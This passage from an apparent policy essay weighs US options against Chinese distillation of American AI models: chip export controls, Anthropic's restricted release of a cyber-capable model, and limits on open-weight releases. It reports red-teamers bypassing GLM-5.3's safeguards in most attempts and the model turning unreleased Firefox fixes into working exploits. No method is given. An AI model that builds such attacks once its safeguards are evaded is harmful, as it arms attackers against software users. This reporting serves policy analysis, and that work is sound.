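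Chip export controls also affect the value of distillation. If distillation makes computing power four times as effective, it reduces a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times, and a twentyfold disadvantage to five times. Selling China more chips could therefore cancel much of what stricter account checks achieve.

### Delayed and restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model could build complete cyberattacks without help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) defends this decision on Anthropic's behalf. The chosen defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model. AISI also values the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare.

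The company loses income from everyone it turns away, and defenders outside the chosen group have to wait along with the attackers. A small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large software company.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, objects that it is too late for this. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies warned that organisations must prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now reserve strong cyber abilities for well-meaning users. Uren agrees, because free open-weight models have nearly caught up.

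Later events support both sides. By September, five months after Mythos Preview, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding a rival's model unsafe, but AISI had also met little resistance from earlier Chinese models. Any PLA unit can download GLM-5.3, so restricted release didn't deny China this ability for long.

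It did give defenders five months, and Uren's objection is weaker against a head start than against a permanent ban. The value of a head start depends on whether defenders use the time. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds a weakness early but is slow to deliver the fix may therefore show attackers where to look.

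It is unclear how much copying contributed to Zhipu's success. Outsiders could not query Mythos Preview freely, which suggests that Zhipu did much of the work itself. But Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, and the September advisory accused Zhipu of distilling American models. The five months could therefore be either $h + c$ or $s$ in the formula above.

### Open research, or accepting some leakage

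After ChatBIT, Cheung called for stronger oversight of open-weight releases. The Unit 96941 case is a reason to extend that oversight to research data, since an American university had put millions of GPT-3.5's answers and a working recipe on public websites. Any control has to come before publication, because access to a published file can't be shut off the way an account can.

Restricting open models and published research would place a heavy burden on Americans. AISI points out that open models allow private hosting and safety research, and Mozilla argues that people can build on them without asking a company's permission. Epoch AI adds that the large laboratories still read academic papers and can copy ideas from open models. If American researchers published less, American companies would also learn less.

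The best objection is that China no longer needs the American releases. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A PLA unit that can download Kimi would lose nothing from a ban on models like Ergo. A rule limited to releases that are better than any Chinese model would make more sense, but in late 2026 it would have covered hardly any general-purpose models.

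The remaining option is to tolerate some copying and concentrate on building better models. Gudibande and colleagues did not write about China, but their conclusion supports this option. They called imitation a moderate concern for companies and thought those with a real lead in data, computing power or algorithms were well placed to keep it. If distillation narrows the gap without closing it, the United States may protect its lead better by spending on new models than on guarding existing ones.

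Just Security rejects this, arguing that Chinese companies that copy an American model and give the copy away reduce the income that pays for the next one. It also warns that the copied abilities could reach the PLA without their safeguards. The first argument is strongest against companies like MiniMax, which sent millions of requests. Copying on that scale costs American companies money and leaves enough traces that they have a chance of detecting it.

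Account checks are unlikely to detect a military laboratory copying one narrow skill in a project as small as the Xidian study. The United States will probably have to accept this kind of leakage, whatever it decides about other kinds.
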